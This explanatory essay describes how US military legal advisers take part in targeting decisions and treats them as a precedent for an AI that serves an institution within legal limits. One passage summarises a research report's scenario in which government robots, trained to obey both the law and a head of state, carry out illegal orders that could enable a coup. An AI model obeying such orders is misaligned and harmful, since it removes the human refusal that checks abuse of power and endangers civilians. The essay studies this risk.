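# Military legal advisers in targeting decisions as a precedent for AI that serves a command and applies the law to it

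## What a military legal adviser does, and the AI design compared with one

A military legal adviser is a lawyer, usually in uniform, who advises a commander on the law that governs military operations. In the US armed forces, a lawyer who serves as a commissioned officer is called a judge advocate, or JAG, and the senior one on a commander's staff is the staff judge advocate. Judge advocates also prosecute and defend soldiers and review contracts, but they are best known for their part in targeting, the process of choosing what to attack and with what. Before a strike, the adviser tells the commander whether the plan is lawful. The adviser belongs to the staff that wrote the plan and, in the American system, has no power to stop the strike.

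Under some proposals for AI in government, the AI would work for a legitimate institution, much as a staff officer does, but would refuse to break the law for it. Nobody has long experience with such a system, but American lawyers have routinely worked on the selection of air targets since the Gulf War of 1990-91. Their work is therefore an obvious precedent, though using it requires a fairly exact idea of what they do.

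### The rules the adviser applies

Most of these rules belong to the law of armed conflict, the international law on how the parties to a war may fight it. Under the rule of distinction, they may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets two conditions for a building or other object to be a military objective. It must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation must offer a definite military advantage at the time. The United States has not ratified the treaty but accepts this definition. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* gives the example of an ordinary home, which is not a target but may become one if the enemy puts a command post in it.

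The treaty's definition of a military objective leaves some room for argument. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the common targeting manual of the US services, includes things that help an enemy sustain a war, which the treaty does not mention in its definition. An American adviser applies the American reading, and so checks the command against a standard that the command's own government partly wrote.

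Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. There is no fixed ratio between the two, and the judgment depends heavily on circumstances. Lieutenant Colonel Kevin Coble, an army judge advocate, illustrates this with two cases in *An Operational Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality* (2025), an essay for the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US Military Academy. In the first, an enemy tank on a hilltop beside several homes is holding up an attacking battalion of about 1,000 soldiers. Destroying the tank would bring a large military advantage, so a commander may lawfully accept the loss of the homes and of people inside them. In the second, the same battalion is dug in around a town while a tank approaches slowly. The tank threatens the operation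 less because the battalion is not trying to move, so the same civilian deaths may be excessive. Coble treats the weighing as a subjective evaluation. If he is right, an adviser will seldom be able to prove a commander wrong about proportionality, but can notice that the commander has left something out.

The law also requires precautions in attack, which means the attacker must take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as checking the target, choosing a different weapon or time, or giving a warning when the attack does not depend on surprise. The attacker must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is no longer lawful.

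Forces must follow the law and also their command's rules of engagement, which are its own orders on when and how they may use force. According to the U.S. Air Force, these rules may be stricter than the law but never looser. They also set out which officer may approve each kind of strike, and much legal advice is about who has that authority. Todd Huntley's *Airstrikes, Civilian Casualties, and the Role of JAGs in the Targeting Process* (2022) describes a film scene in which a commander is about to lose her chance to hit two suicide bombers while a young girl stands just outside their building. Her lawyer tells her that someone higher in the chain of command must approve the strike, not that it is illegal. Huntley, who advised special operations task forces as a navy judge advocate at various times between 2006 and 2016, thinks the scene is not so different from real life.

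### One planned strike

Suppose an analyst believes that an armed group runs a radio command post from a two-storey house at the edge of a town. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's procedure, the commander has already set the campaign's objectives, and a target has to serve them. The analyst nominates the house and opens an electronic folder for intelligence, plans and legal information about it. If the commander sees a high risk of misidentifying the house, the intelligence agencies can vet the nomination, though their answer does not bind the commander. A validation board then checks the house against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. If it passes, it goes on a list of valid targets, with or without restrictions. Hospitals, schools and embassies are normally on a separate no-strike list.

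The Joint Chiefs of Staff make the staff judge advocate responsible for reviewing both the selection of targets and the assignment of forces to them, and they want a lawyer immediately available at every level of command. Huntley explains that a judge advocate sits on the targeting board with operations officers, intelligence analysts, planners, logisticians and weapons specialists. The lawyer mostly sees the work of these other members, such as intelligence reports and the proposed choice of weapon, and mostly contributes by asking questions about it, such as how recent a report is, how reliable its source is, and what connects a particular house to the enemy. Huntley used to ask the staff for "specific and articulable facts", and found that having to explain a conclusion either confirmed it or exposed a gap.

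Once the house is a valid target, specialists match a weapon to it and estimate the harm to its surroundings. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) describes the method, which has five levels, each more detailed than the last. Each level gives a result of "low" or "high", and the analysts go on to the next level only if the result is high.

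Suppose the command post has two homes near it, one 40 metres from its outer wall and the other 12 metres away. For each weapon, the analysts look up a collateral effects radius, the distance within which the danger exceeds a fixed threshold. In the first three levels, the threshold is a 10 per cent chance of serious wounds to a person standing unprotected in the open. If the radius for the preferred bomb is 60 metres, both homes lie inside it, so the result is high.

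At level four the warhead must explode inside the target building or below ground, so that the building or the ground absorbs the fragments, and the threshold becomes 1 per cent structural damage to the neighbouring buildings. If a smaller bomb with this kind of fuse has a radius of 20 metres, the farther home, at 40 metres, is now safe by the method's standard, but the nearer one, at 12 metres, is not, so the result is still high.

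At level five, analysts estimate civilian casualties. Suppose they expect three from a strike at night, when the family next door is asleep at home, and one from a strike at midday. Under the 2015 instruction, they compared each estimate with a cutoff that the rules of engagement set for the operation. If the cutoff was two, the midday strike fell below it, but the night strike exceeded it and so became a "sensitive" target, which went to a special review for decision at the level of the secretary of defense or the president.

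The cutoff determined who had to decide, not whether the strike was lawful. Even one expected death might be excessive if the command post hardly mattered, and three might not be if the post directed the whole enemy force. Pentagon officials removed the cutoff from doctrine in 2018, Defense Daily reported. The method survives, and a course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) still includes it. Its main use for the lawyer is probably comparing alternatives. If a midday strike with the smaller bomb would serve the commander's purpose equally well, the duty to take precautions gives the lawyer a strong reason to press for it.

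The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that the estimate leaves out people who happen to walk or drive past, explosions of ammunition or fuel stored at the target, and weapons that malfunction. A lawyer who relies on the estimate leaves them out too. Huntley acknowledges that the judge advocate is no expert in weapons or intelligence and should not overrule those who are. He concludes that the lawyer must attend the planning meetings and understand how the staff reached its figures, and that a lawyer who waits in an office for questions has failed.

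The planners now put the house on a draft list of priorities, which the commander approves, rejects or amends. A unit then receives orders, plans the flight and confirms that the target is still what the folder describes. After the strike, analysts assess the damage to the target, the weapon's performance and the harm to civilians, and recommend whether to attack again. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Advice in Modern Aerial Warfare*, the geographer Craig Jones reports that lawyers are involved, in varying degrees, from planning to the investigation of completed strikes. He interviewed more than 60 legal advisers, commanders and other military personnel, mainly about American and Israeli practice.

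The lawyer never makes the decision. A commander who is told that a strike would be unlawful can still order it, and then bears the legal responsibility. Huntley says explicitly that the judge advocate has no veto and that having one present does not ensure compliance with the law. His is one lawyer's account, and the manuals describe how the process should work. Neither shows how often commanders change a plan because of a lawyer's advice.

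### When there are minutes or seconds

Officers distinguish deliberate targeting, which may take weeks or months, from dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that turn up during operations. Deliberate targeting is more orderly, but for some time it has been less common. According to Jones, about 85 per cent of targets in the US-led campaign against Islamic State that began in 2014 were dynamic.

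The same law applies to deliberate and dynamic strikes. In a dynamic strike, the staff find a possible target, fix its position, track it, decide whether and how to attack it, engage it and assess the result. The check against the law and the rules of engagement is part of the fourth step, though staff may carry out several steps at once. A judge advocate sits in the operations centre or "strike cell", which works around the clock, and asks much the same questions as in a deliberate strike. But there may be no time to find the answers, and the commander has only the intelligence and weapons already available.

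Jones describes how this worked at a special operations headquarters in Baghdad. Everyone whose approval a strike required, including the lawyers, had a table-tennis paddle that was green on one side and red on the other. When all the paddles showed green, the commander authorised the strike. An official who had worked there told Jones that the process sometimes took seconds. The lawyer had no more of a formal veto here than elsewhere, but a red paddle must have worked much like one for as long as the commander chose to wait for green.

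A planned strike can also turn into a hurried one. Coble imagines a task force that has studied an enemy leader's movements and plans to hit his car with a drone in open country. Just before the attack, the leader stops and picks up a hitchhiker. The commander must redo the proportionality judgement immediately. If the leader directs chemical attacks and may not be found again, the death of one civilian may well not be excessive. In a counter-insurgency, where civilian deaths help the enemy, the same death may reduce the strike's advantage. A lawyer with a minute to speak can remind the commander of both points, but perhaps do little more.

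Strikes in self-defence, when troops are under fire or believe an attack is imminent, receive even less review. There is often no formal damage estimate, though proportionality still applies, and the senior person on the ground may have authority to call in a strike that would otherwise need a general's approval. The lawyer, if there is one, is in the distant operations centre that coordinates the aircraft. Huntley accepts that these strikes carry a greater risk to civilians and attributes it to the lack of time for more intelligence and a detailed estimate. Legal review is therefore most limited where mistakes are most likely, but more lawyers would not necessarily have prevented the mistakes, since the same shortage of time and information causes both the mistakes and the limited review.

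### From the locked door to the operations floor

Military lawyers' role in targeting is fairly recent. During the Vietnam War they had almost no part in it, and Jones records that they were literally locked out of the rooms where officers chose targets for aircraft. The change began with the My Lai massacre of 1968, in which American soldiers killed more than 300 civilians. An army investigation found that poor training in the laws of war was one of the causes. The Defense Department responded with a Law of War Program, under which military lawyers helped teach the law and draft rules of engagement. Additional Protocol I, in Article 82, then required its parties to make legal advisers available to commanders.

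There was also a second motive, which affects how far the lawyers can serve as a check. Many veterans of Vietnam believed that the laws of war had restricted them and helped to lose the war. Military lawyers answered that most of the restraints had been political, and that the law permitted a good deal that commanders thought it forbade. This debate gave rise to the field of operational law, which covers the domestic and international law that applies to planning and carrying out military operations. Its early advocates presented the law partly as a means of fighting more effectively, so lawyers gained their role in operations at least in part by being useful to those already running them.

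In the Gulf War of 1990-91, military legal advisers took part in air targeting systematically for the first time, working from headquarters in Florida and bunkers in Riyadh to vet planned targets. Their place was not yet secure, and one prominent air force planner had a legal adviser removed from the targeting cell over what Jones calls a clash of personalities. After 2001 the role became routine, above all at the air operations centre at Al Udeid in Qatar, where the lawyers were eventually given sleeping quarters closer to the operations floor so that they could reach it within minutes. One adviser told Jones that he had given legal advice on well over 1,000 targeting operations in Afghanistan alone.

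### The layered AI design

The AI counterpart to the legal adviser has a layered design, in which the AI serves an institutional principal within legal side-constraints. A principal is the person or body whose instructions an agent carries out. An institutional principal is an office or body acting through its proper procedures, rather than the individual who holds the office. A legal side-constraint is a limit that stops an agent from acting unlawfully, whatever its principal wants. The agent does not weigh this limit against the benefits of the task, as it would weigh cost or delay.

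If such a system served on the staff that planned the attack on the command post, the first layer would make it work for the command. It would sort intelligence, draft options and follow the commander's priorities even where it might have preferred others, but it would not take orders from a commander whose superiors had relieved him. The second layer would make it refuse to help plan an attack on a working hospital, even if the order came through the proper chain of command.

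The AI resembles a judge advocate only in part. A judge advocate advises on what other people propose to do, and they can go ahead without the advocate's agreement. The AI would do some of the work itself, and its legal limits would apply to its own conduct. It would therefore have both the lawyer's role of judging whether an order is lawful and the subordinate's role of carrying it out or refusing.

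The worry behind the design comes from that second role. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, starts from the observation that even dictators need soldiers to follow their orders and officials to process them, and some may refuse. If a leader could replace these people with AI systems loyal to him alone, that check would disappear without anyone voting to abolish it. In one of the report's scenarios, a government under threat of war hurriedly buys robots to replace soldiers. Their makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first. In some circumstances the robots then carry out illegal orders, including orders that could enable a coup.

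The scenario involves machines far more capable and independent than those armies used when Forethought published it, and it doesn't show how likely the outcome is. It does identify the gap that a layered design would fill by putting the law first. Forethought likewise recommends rules that make AI systems follow the law, but recognizes that such rules leave hard cases open, including how much legal risk a system should accept and what it should do when two authorities disagree about what is legal or when it lacks the facts to judge. The lawyer in the strike cell faces this last problem all the time.

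The history of judge advocates suggests why one might want the check inside the command despite all this. Lawyers whom commanders shut out in Vietnam could not question targets they never saw, while Huntley could ask how old a report was because he was sitting next to the analyst who had it. But a commander can also hurry, ignore or send away an adviser inside the command, and that adviser's standing depends on being useful. It is therefore unclear whether one agent can both serve a command and check it.

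## What law and professional rules let the adviser do

Article 82 of Additional Protocol I, the treaty rule behind military legal advisers, leaves states a choice in nearly every phrase. States must ensure that advisers "are available, when necessary, to advise military commanders at the appropriate level" on how to apply the Geneva Conventions and the Protocol, and on how to teach both to the troops.

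### Article 82, phrase by phrase

The duty to make advisers available falls on the state, and the sentence does not oblige a commander to consult one. The duty applies "at all times", which covers peace as well as war, according to *Legal Advisers in Armed Forces*, a 2021 factsheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that prepared the first draft of the Protocol. In peacetime the advisers mostly teach.

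"When necessary" leaves open who decides when an adviser is needed. In the ICRC's view, a state must still create the post but may decide how widely to use it. Some states may appoint an adviser at nearly every level of command, others only at higher headquarters and military academies, and others may call on lawyers only in exceptional situations.

The state also chooses the "appropriate level". Dinstein (2021), in *Legal Advisers in the Field during Armed Conflict*, explains that in land warfare states used to prefer posting lawyers to the headquarters of a division or larger formation. They now increasingly post them to brigades, and even to smaller formations that act independently. In air and naval campaigns, the lawyers usually work at the central command.

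Because the adviser's task is only to advise, Article 82 provides no veto and does not require the commander to follow the advice. Nor does it guarantee independence, because it does not mention rank, term of office, protection from dismissal or a right to see the commander. Dinstein thinks that, in practice, the job requires access to commanders, enough seniority and some distance from the chain of command, but a state could neglect all of these without breaching the wording of the article.

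A state may also give its legal advisers more power than the treaty does. Dinstein reports that Israeli military lawyers can in practice veto a commander's decision, which he considers unique. Treaties, statutes and professional codes can establish what an adviser may do and what a commander must do, but they are poor evidence of how either behaves, because one commander may treat a purely advisory objection as final while another ignores it.

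Even in Israel the lawyers' presence has been controversial. The Winograd Commission, which investigated the 2006 war with Hezbollah, concluded that commanders in battle should concentrate on fighting and not spend crucial time with legal advisers. Dinstein replies that the advisers work at the headquarters of large formations, where staff discussions are routine anyway, and that commanders often ask for advice themselves because they would rather pause than face prosecution later.

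That fear of prosecution gives the advice some of the force that Article 82 does not give it. According to Dinstein, a court would treat a commander's refusal to follow legal advice as a reason for a heavier sentence. He also argues that a court should not convict a commander who relied in good faith on advice that was not manifestly wrong, though it might convict the lawyer as an accomplice. The second point is his own argument, and American doctrine is less forgiving. Baker, Altenburg and colleagues (2025) write in *The Role of the Judge Advocates General and of Judge Advocates*, a primer for an American Bar Association committee, that the commander is accountable regardless of the legal advice. If Dinstein is right, commanders have a good reason to ask a lawyer, but also a reason to prefer one who tends to say yes.

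### Where the rule came from, and whom it binds

The gaps in Article 82 make more sense given what its drafters were trying to fix. The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 contained no provision on legal advisers. *Commentary on the Additional Protocols of 8 June 1977* (Sandoz, Swinarski and Zimmermann, 1987) records that the ICRC wrote its draft Protocols after government experts met in 1971 and 1972. *Role of legal advisers in armed forces* (1978), an article in the ICRC's journal, credits the Canadian experts with introducing the idea of compulsory legal advisers. It calls the provision bold and adds that the idea changed in both substance and presentation during the debate.

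The ICRC's delegate, a Mr Martin, explained the advisers' role in a statement reproduced in *Organization for Battle*, an article on the judge advocate's responsibility under Article 82. He said that many violations arose from unfamiliarity with the rules, and he expected advisers mainly to make sure that the troops were properly instructed and to answer any questions. An adviser without a veto can do a great deal about ignorance, but has only persuasion and the threat of later consequences against a commander who knows the rule and means to break it.

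The ICRC now regards the duty to provide legal advisers as customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. In its view, the duty applies in civil wars as well as wars between states. The ICRC finds no such duty for armed groups, but they cannot use the lack of an adviser as an excuse for a violation.

The United States has not ratified the Protocol and objects to many parts of it, but Dinstein notes that it does not dissent from Article 82. It is harder to say whether the United States considers itself legally bound to follow that article. EJIL: Talk!'s *The United States' Practical Approach to Identifying Customary Law of Armed Conflict* explains that custom arises from extensive and virtually uniform practice that states follow out of a sense of legal obligation. Employing thousands of military lawyers does not by itself show that sense of obligation,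 because a state can do so simply because it finds them useful.

American policy is clearer. The U.S. government (2024) told an international Red Cross conference that legal advisers advise commanders on the law of war under a Defense Department directive. The ICRC's *Availability of Legal Advisers* traces the integration of lawyers into American operations to the Law of War Program, which followed My Lai and dates from 1974, three years before the Protocol. The practice therefore doesn't depend on the Protocol, but a department can rewrite its own directive much more easily than a state can leave a treaty.

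### One superior or two

A state must also decide whom the adviser answers to. According to the 2003 edition of the ICRC factsheet *Legal advisers in armed forces*, the adviser may serve either under the commander of the unit or headquarters alone, or under both the commander and the defence ministry's legal department.

When an adviser reports only to the commander, the commander has little reason to suspect divided loyalty and will probably share plans more freely. But the commander also has a large say in the adviser's career. A legal department in the ministry can support a lawyer who has annoyed a general and keep advice consistent across units. It offers less protection when the minister wants the operation, because it works for the minister.

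The American arrangement is close to the second option. Besides the commander, a staff judge advocate has a professional superior, The Judge Advocate General (TJAG), who heads the service's legal corps. By statute, the army's TJAG directs the members of the corps in their duties. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a review of legal work. His memo, *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions* (Department of War, 2026), requires the rating chains, the lines of superiors who assess an officer's performance, to reflect the control that TJAGs or civilian general counsels have over lawyers' legal work.

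TJAGs, however, are outside the operational chain of command, which runs from the President through the secretary of defense to the combatant commanders, the generals and admirals in charge of a region or function. Baker and colleagues explain that TJAGs advise the leaders of their services on matters such as personnel and legislation, and do not give operational advice to commanders in the field. So a lawyer in a strike cell who disagrees with the commander can turn to a professional superior, but that superior is not part of the chain that orders the strike.

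### The American independence statutes

Congress has provided some of the protection that Article 82 lacks. In the army, Section 7037 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code bars any officer or employee of the Defense Department from interfering with TJAG's ability to give independent legal advice to the service's leaders. It gives the same protection to judge advocates who advise commanders in military units. Similar provisions protect legal advisers in the other services and the legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

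Congress added the army provision in October 2004, after senior military lawyers objected to the Bush administration's legal advice on interrogating detainees. Much of that advice came from the Justice Department and the White House, but the statute restrains only people in the Defense Department, so it does not cover the President or the attorney general.

Section 7037 also protects only the giving of advice. A commander who listens to the lawyer and then does the opposite has not interfered, and one who never asks for advice probably hasn't either. The statute neither defines interference nor sets a penalty for it.

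TJAG's own job is only partly secure. Before 2004, the law provided that the army's TJAG normally served four years but let the President end the appointment at any time. Congress replaced this with a plain four-year term, without listing grounds for removal. The next section of the code, by contrast, allows removal of the chief of the Army Reserve "for cause". Hegseth dismissed the TJAGs of the army and air force in early 2025 despite the fixed term.

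*Safeguarding the Role of America's Military Lawyers* (West, 2026), a paper for the advocacy group Protect Democracy, proposes that Congress allow a Judge Advocate General (TJAG) to be removed only for good cause. So far Congress has required the secretary to notify it and give a reason within five days after a removal. That may make a dismissal more embarrassing, but the notice comes after the officer has left.

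Rank matters for a more practical reason, which is access to meetings. West quotes a defence official on what happens to a two-star general at a high-level meeting: "you're against the wall. You're not at the table." Some meetings admitted only three- and four-star officers. In 2008 Congress required that TJAGs have a third star so that they could take part in such discussions. It dropped the requirement in the 2017 defence act as part of a general reduction in the number of generals and admirals, but TJAGs kept the third star until 2025. Under the March 2026 memo, the department will consider a TJAG for a third star if the civilian secretary of the service recommends it. TJAGs therefore depend for that rank on an official they advise and may have to contradict.

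The memo orders the services to preserve TJAGs' statutory independence. It also recommends giving TJAGs responsibility for the law of armed conflict and the rest of operational law, with the power to issue "dispositive" opinions in coordination with the services' general counsels. But Defense One (2026) reported that some military lawyers and other experts feared this division of work would severely weaken legal oversight. By May 2026 Hegseth had announced a panel to examine the military legal system more thoroughly, so these arrangements may not last.

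### Whose lawyer, and what happens when the client plans a crime

Judge advocates must also follow their service's rules of professional conduct, which closely resemble those for civilian lawyers. A lawyer owes the client loyalty and confidentiality. According to Just Security's *Professional Responsibility and the Boat Strikes*, a judge advocate's client is normally the service, not the commander or the command. The main exceptions arise when a judge advocate represents an individual, for instance at a court-martial. Commanders still tend to think of the staff judge advocate as "their" lawyer.

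The army is therefore an institutional principal, in the terms of the layered AI design. It can act only through people, and the lawyer has to judge when a commander is no longer acting on its behalf. The rules help by putting the law above any client's wishes. The *Rules of Professional Conduct* in the Code of Federal Regulations require Navy lawyers to obey the law and military regulations and to counsel their clients to do the same.

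If a commander plans something unlawful, the lawyer's first duty is to speak up. The army's rules require independent judgement and candid advice, which may include moral and political considerations. Maurer (2025), a retired army judge advocate, writes in *Are Military Lawyers Being Sidelined?* that lawyers must offer advice even when nobody asks, if the plan is likely to have serious legal consequences. Just Security adds that a lawyer with substantial misgivings should put them in writing, because others will later take silence for agreement.

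The army's Rule 1.2(d) also bars a lawyer from advising or assisting conduct that the lawyer "knows" is criminal or fraudulent. In the earlier example of the radio command post, suppose the lawyer thinks that three civilian deaths would probably be excessive, while the commander thinks the post is important enough to justify them. The lawyer suspects that the strike would be unlawful but can hardly claim to know that it would be a crime, so the rule does not prevent the lawyer from continuing to work on the plan.

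The standard for withdrawing from the work is lower. A lawyer may seek to withdraw if they reasonably believe that the client's course of action is criminal, or if they find it repugnant. Just Security's contributors argue that reasonable belief should be the test for assistance too, because helping someone commit a crime is so serious. An army lawyer with grounds to withdraw must still continue if a competent authority orders it. The lawyer can then appeal to another authority or ask to leave the service, but either request may fail. The order presumably doesn't lift the ban on assisting a known crime, but it keeps a lawyer with strong doubts working on the operation.

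Superiors can also reduce the lawyer's room for judgement, for example by telling the lawyer to assume that the campaign as a whole is lawful and to review only how a strike will be carried out. According to analysis published by Just Security, it is unclear whether the rules permit this, though the lawyer would have to tell the client about the limitation. Under Rule 5.2, a junior lawyer does not break the rules by following a supervising lawyer's reasonable answer to an arguable question of professional duty. The navy sensibly requires that answer to be in writing. An army lawyer can also ask a Professional Conduct Council to interpret the rules, but the request goes through the lawyer's own supervisors and would be of little use during a strike.

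The U.S. Army's *Army Regulation 27–26* (2025) now applies the professional rules to army lawyers' non-legal official duties. A judge advocate who helps with planning is therefore still bound by those rules. The layered AI design would similarly apply the same legal limits to all of a system's work.

### Executive Order 14215

All these duties assume that the adviser can form a view of what the law is. On 18 February 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025). Most of it concerns civilian regulatory agencies, but section 7 makes the legal opinions of the President and the attorney general "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties". No employee may advance a contrary interpretation "as the position of the United States" unless the President authorises it or the attorney general does so in writing.

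The argument for central control, set out in section 1 of the order, rests on democratic accountability. The Constitution gives executive power to a President whom voters can replace, and officials who act without the President's supervision escape that accountability. They may also apply the law inconsistently, which is a real concern for armed forces. If lawyers at two headquarters disagree about whether members of some group are lawful targets, pilots on the same mission could be working under different rules. The executive branch already had central interpretation long before 2025, through binding opinions from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC).

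Maurer argues that the order is incompatible with a lawyer's professional duties and an officer's oath to the Constitution. He imagines a President who orders special forces to abduct the teenage daughter of a Mexican drug trafficker to make her father surrender. If the President or the attorney general declares the abduction lawful, he writes, the commander's senior legal adviser could not recommend disobedience on the ground that it is unlawful. Others worry about the effect on officers who never receive such an order. Don Christensen, a former chief prosecutor of the air force, told CNN's Britzky that officers might hesitate to do their duty for fear that Trump would have them punished.

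Section 7 may not apply to judge advocates. The order takes its definition of "employees" from section 2105 of Title 5, which concerns the civil service, and federal law excludes the uniformed services from the civil service. Even if judge advocates are exempt, that may not help them much, because the order still binds the civilian officials above them and the President can command officers directly. Officials must carry out the order consistently with applicable law, including the independence statutes, but those statutes do not restrain the attorney general.

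Even if section 7 applies to judge advocates, they should still be able to give some independent advice. A lawyer who privately tells a commander, "I think this is unlawful, though the attorney general disagrees", is not obviously stating the position of the United States. The attorney general is also unlikely to have an opinion on whether a particular report about a house is out of date. Central opinions are much more likely to settle earlier questions, such as whether an armed conflict exists and who counts as an enemy. If one of those answers is wrong, an adviser can check every later step carefully and still approve an unlawful strike.

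Rule 5.2 of the professional rules suggests a reasonable limit to deference, since it protects a junior lawyer who follows a supervisor only where the question is arguable and the supervisor's answer is reasonable. If lawyers treated the attorney general's opinions this way, they would accept them on most disputed points, which would achieve much of the consistency the order is meant to produce. They would still reject an opinion that permitted the abduction in Maurer's example. Section 7 contains no such exception. A legal side-constraint on an AI would need one, or the principal could remove the constraint by issuing an opinion.

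## What military lawyers and commanders say about the advice

Even where a statute protects a lawyer's right to object to a strike, the lawyer may not object and the commander may not listen. Because the records of most strikes are classified, much of the evidence on whether lawyers object and commanders listen comes from interviews, essays and speeches. Some people read this evidence as showing that legal advisers keep commanders from using force they would otherwise have used (the restraint reading). Others read it as showing that advisers help commanders use force, by removing doubts about whether they may strike and giving them a defence against blame (the licence reading).

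### Twenty judge advocates

*Military Lawyers on the Battlefield* (Dickinson, 2010) gives some support to the restraint reading. Scholars had long disputed whether states obey international law, mostly without data, and Laura Dickinson, a law professor, wanted evidence. She interviewed twenty judge advocates, most of whom had served in Iraq or Afghanistan in the previous five years. The army's school for judge advocates in Virginia gave permission, and many of the interviews took place there. Most of the officers had been in the corps for about eight years and had returned for a second round of training. Some suggested others for her to interview.

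Dickinson drew on organisation theory about when specialists who uphold a rule can get colleagues with other jobs to follow it. She set out four conditions, based partly on Serge Taylor's 1984 book about environmental impact statements in government agencies. The specialists should work alongside the people who run operations, understand and believe in the rules, have their own hierarchy, and be able to bring about rewards or penalties.

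In Dickinson's account, judge advocates meet these conditions fairly well. They deploy with the units they advise, share training in the law of armed conflict, and can take a problem to a more senior lawyer. Penalties come through the military's own criminal code, under which disobeying an order is an offence and a commander can punish minor offences without a trial. Judge advocates advise on these cases, which gives soldiers a reason to take the lawyers seriously. But a lawyer can hardly use that power against the commander, where it matters most. She also cites a New York Times report from August 2007 that the trials of marines over killings in Iraq were "withering".

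Besides the interviews, she uses My Lai and the 2003 dispute over interrogation, in which senior uniformed lawyers wrote memoranda opposing harsh methods. The memoranda are good evidence that the lawyers believed in the rules and felt able to say so, but weaker evidence that they had influence, because the administration could rely on civilian lawyers who disagreed.

Dickinson's sample probably leans towards lawyers for whom the system had worked. Officers who returned to the school after eight years had chosen to stay in the corps, so the sample would have missed anyone who had resigned after a quarrel with a commander. Most of the interview citations come from eight of the twenty interviewees. Since all twenty were judge advocates, Dickinson could not compare them with advisers who lacked a separate hierarchy or had no part in military justice. Her study makes the four conditions plausible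 but does not measure how much any of them matters.

Meeting all of them at once is also difficult, because a lawyer who works closely with the operations staff has more to lose by disappointing that staff.

### The pressure to find a yes

In *No Legal Objection, Per Se* (2021), Eric Liddick, an army judge advocate, describes advising a special operations task force. He slept with a pager near his head. He writes that no one wanted to hear "no". Some of his colleagues saw the lawyer as an obstructive outsider, so he worked hard to be accepted and to bring them solutions as well as problems.

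One morning Liddick's pager woke him at about five with news that the task force had lost a man. About four hours later he was watching three people on a screen, two of them on bicycles and one who might have been a boy. The staff believed that the three had taken part in the firefight that killed the soldier, or at least sympathised with those who had. With about twenty people watching Liddick, the commander asked him whether there were any issues. He was uncomfortable and his instinct was to wait, but he had no legal objection "per se", and he told the commander he had none. He will never be certain that the three deserved to die, and he still wonders whether he could have prevented the loss of innocent lives by insisting on something different.

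Part of Liddick's doubt looks legal, though he presents it as a moral doubt that the law did not address. Under the rule of distinction, sympathising with the enemy does not make a person a lawful target, so it mattered a great deal whether these three had fought. The essay does not describe the intelligence, which may have been good enough. If it wasn't, the right answer was that he could not yet tell, and nobody in the room seems to have considered that answer.

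Another officer had once advised Liddick to give only legal advice. The officer explained that a commander can disregard a worry from anyone else on the staff, but may hesitate if the lawyer voices the same worry, even when it has nothing to do with law. This caution about influence is reasonable, but it has the odd result that the adviser whose doubts carry the most weight should not raise any that fall outside the law. Liddick came to think that the commander is asking both whether he may strike and whether he should.

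Michael Karnavas, a lawyer who has written about Jones's work, suggests that distance from the devastation makes it easier to give clients the advice they want. Liddick felt that distance made his responsibility heavier, because he was in no danger and could not think of the choice as kill or be killed. Both may be right, since Liddick gave the commander the answer the people in the room wanted and suffered for it afterwards.

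In *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2025), Zach Cohen attributes part of the pressure on military lawyers to the army's evaluation system. Cohen is an army captain who served as an engineer officer, including with the Rangers, before the army sent him to law school. Each officer has a rater, who assesses performance, and a senior rater, who assesses potential. For a judge advocate who advises a unit on operations, the rater is the staff judge advocate, but the senior rater is the unit's commander. The senior rater ticks a box such as "Highly Qualified" or "Most Qualified", and Cohen maintains that promotion boards look at little else. An officer with too few high ratings has to leave the army. A lawyer who objects to a strike may therefore disappoint the person with the most influence over the lawyer's career.

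If Cohen is right that a commander's evaluation of a legal adviser counts for more than the senior lawyer's, the separate legal hierarchy gives less protection than Dickinson's conditions require.

Lawyers also hear conflicting messages about how close to the legal limit they should let a commander go. In a 2017 memorandum, Defense Secretary James Mattis told the department to play in the "ethical midfield". Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency and the CIA, liked to say that he was not doing his job well enough unless he had chalk dust on his cleats from playing close to the sideline. Both approaches are lawful, but Hayden's leaves no margin for error if a lawyer misjudges where the limit is.

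Cohen proposes to remove commanders from lawyers' evaluations, as Congress did for military judges in 1968. He concedes that lawyers might then become less responsive to commanders and that colleagues might see them even more as outsiders. Losing colleagues' trust seems the more serious risk, since a commander who cannot mark a lawyer down can still stop inviting the lawyer to meetings. Hegseth's memo of March 2026 moves the rating chains partway towards Cohen's proposal.

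Cohen describes an incentive but does not show how often lawyers give in to it. He names no judge advocate whom a commander rated poorly for an unwelcome opinion. He opens with a fictional scene, based partly on Liddick's essay, in which a tired lawyer must decide whether a man on a screen is too close to a building.

### Commanders for and against

At an event held by the think tank CNAS in October 2025, retired Admiral John Richardson, once the US Navy's most senior officer, called judge advocates "absolutely essential advisors to the operational commander". He recalled that his lawyer attended every one of his morning meetings, according to the transcript, *Judge Advocates General* (2025). He saw a "kernel of truth" in the complaint that the military had become over-cautious, but he attributed the caution to commanders. He had wanted thorough legal advice so that he could decide where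 to take risks. He was praising lawyers mainly as a source of information, and said less about their role in limiting what a commander does.

James Baker, who was the National Security Council's legal adviser and later co-wrote the bar association primer on judge advocates, warned at the same event that officials do not wait for an absent lawyer. He admires military lawyers, but he said that judge advocates, with their can-do habits, sometimes work towards "yes", the same tendency that troubled Liddick. He used to remind them to get there "with honor" and with the Constitution intact.

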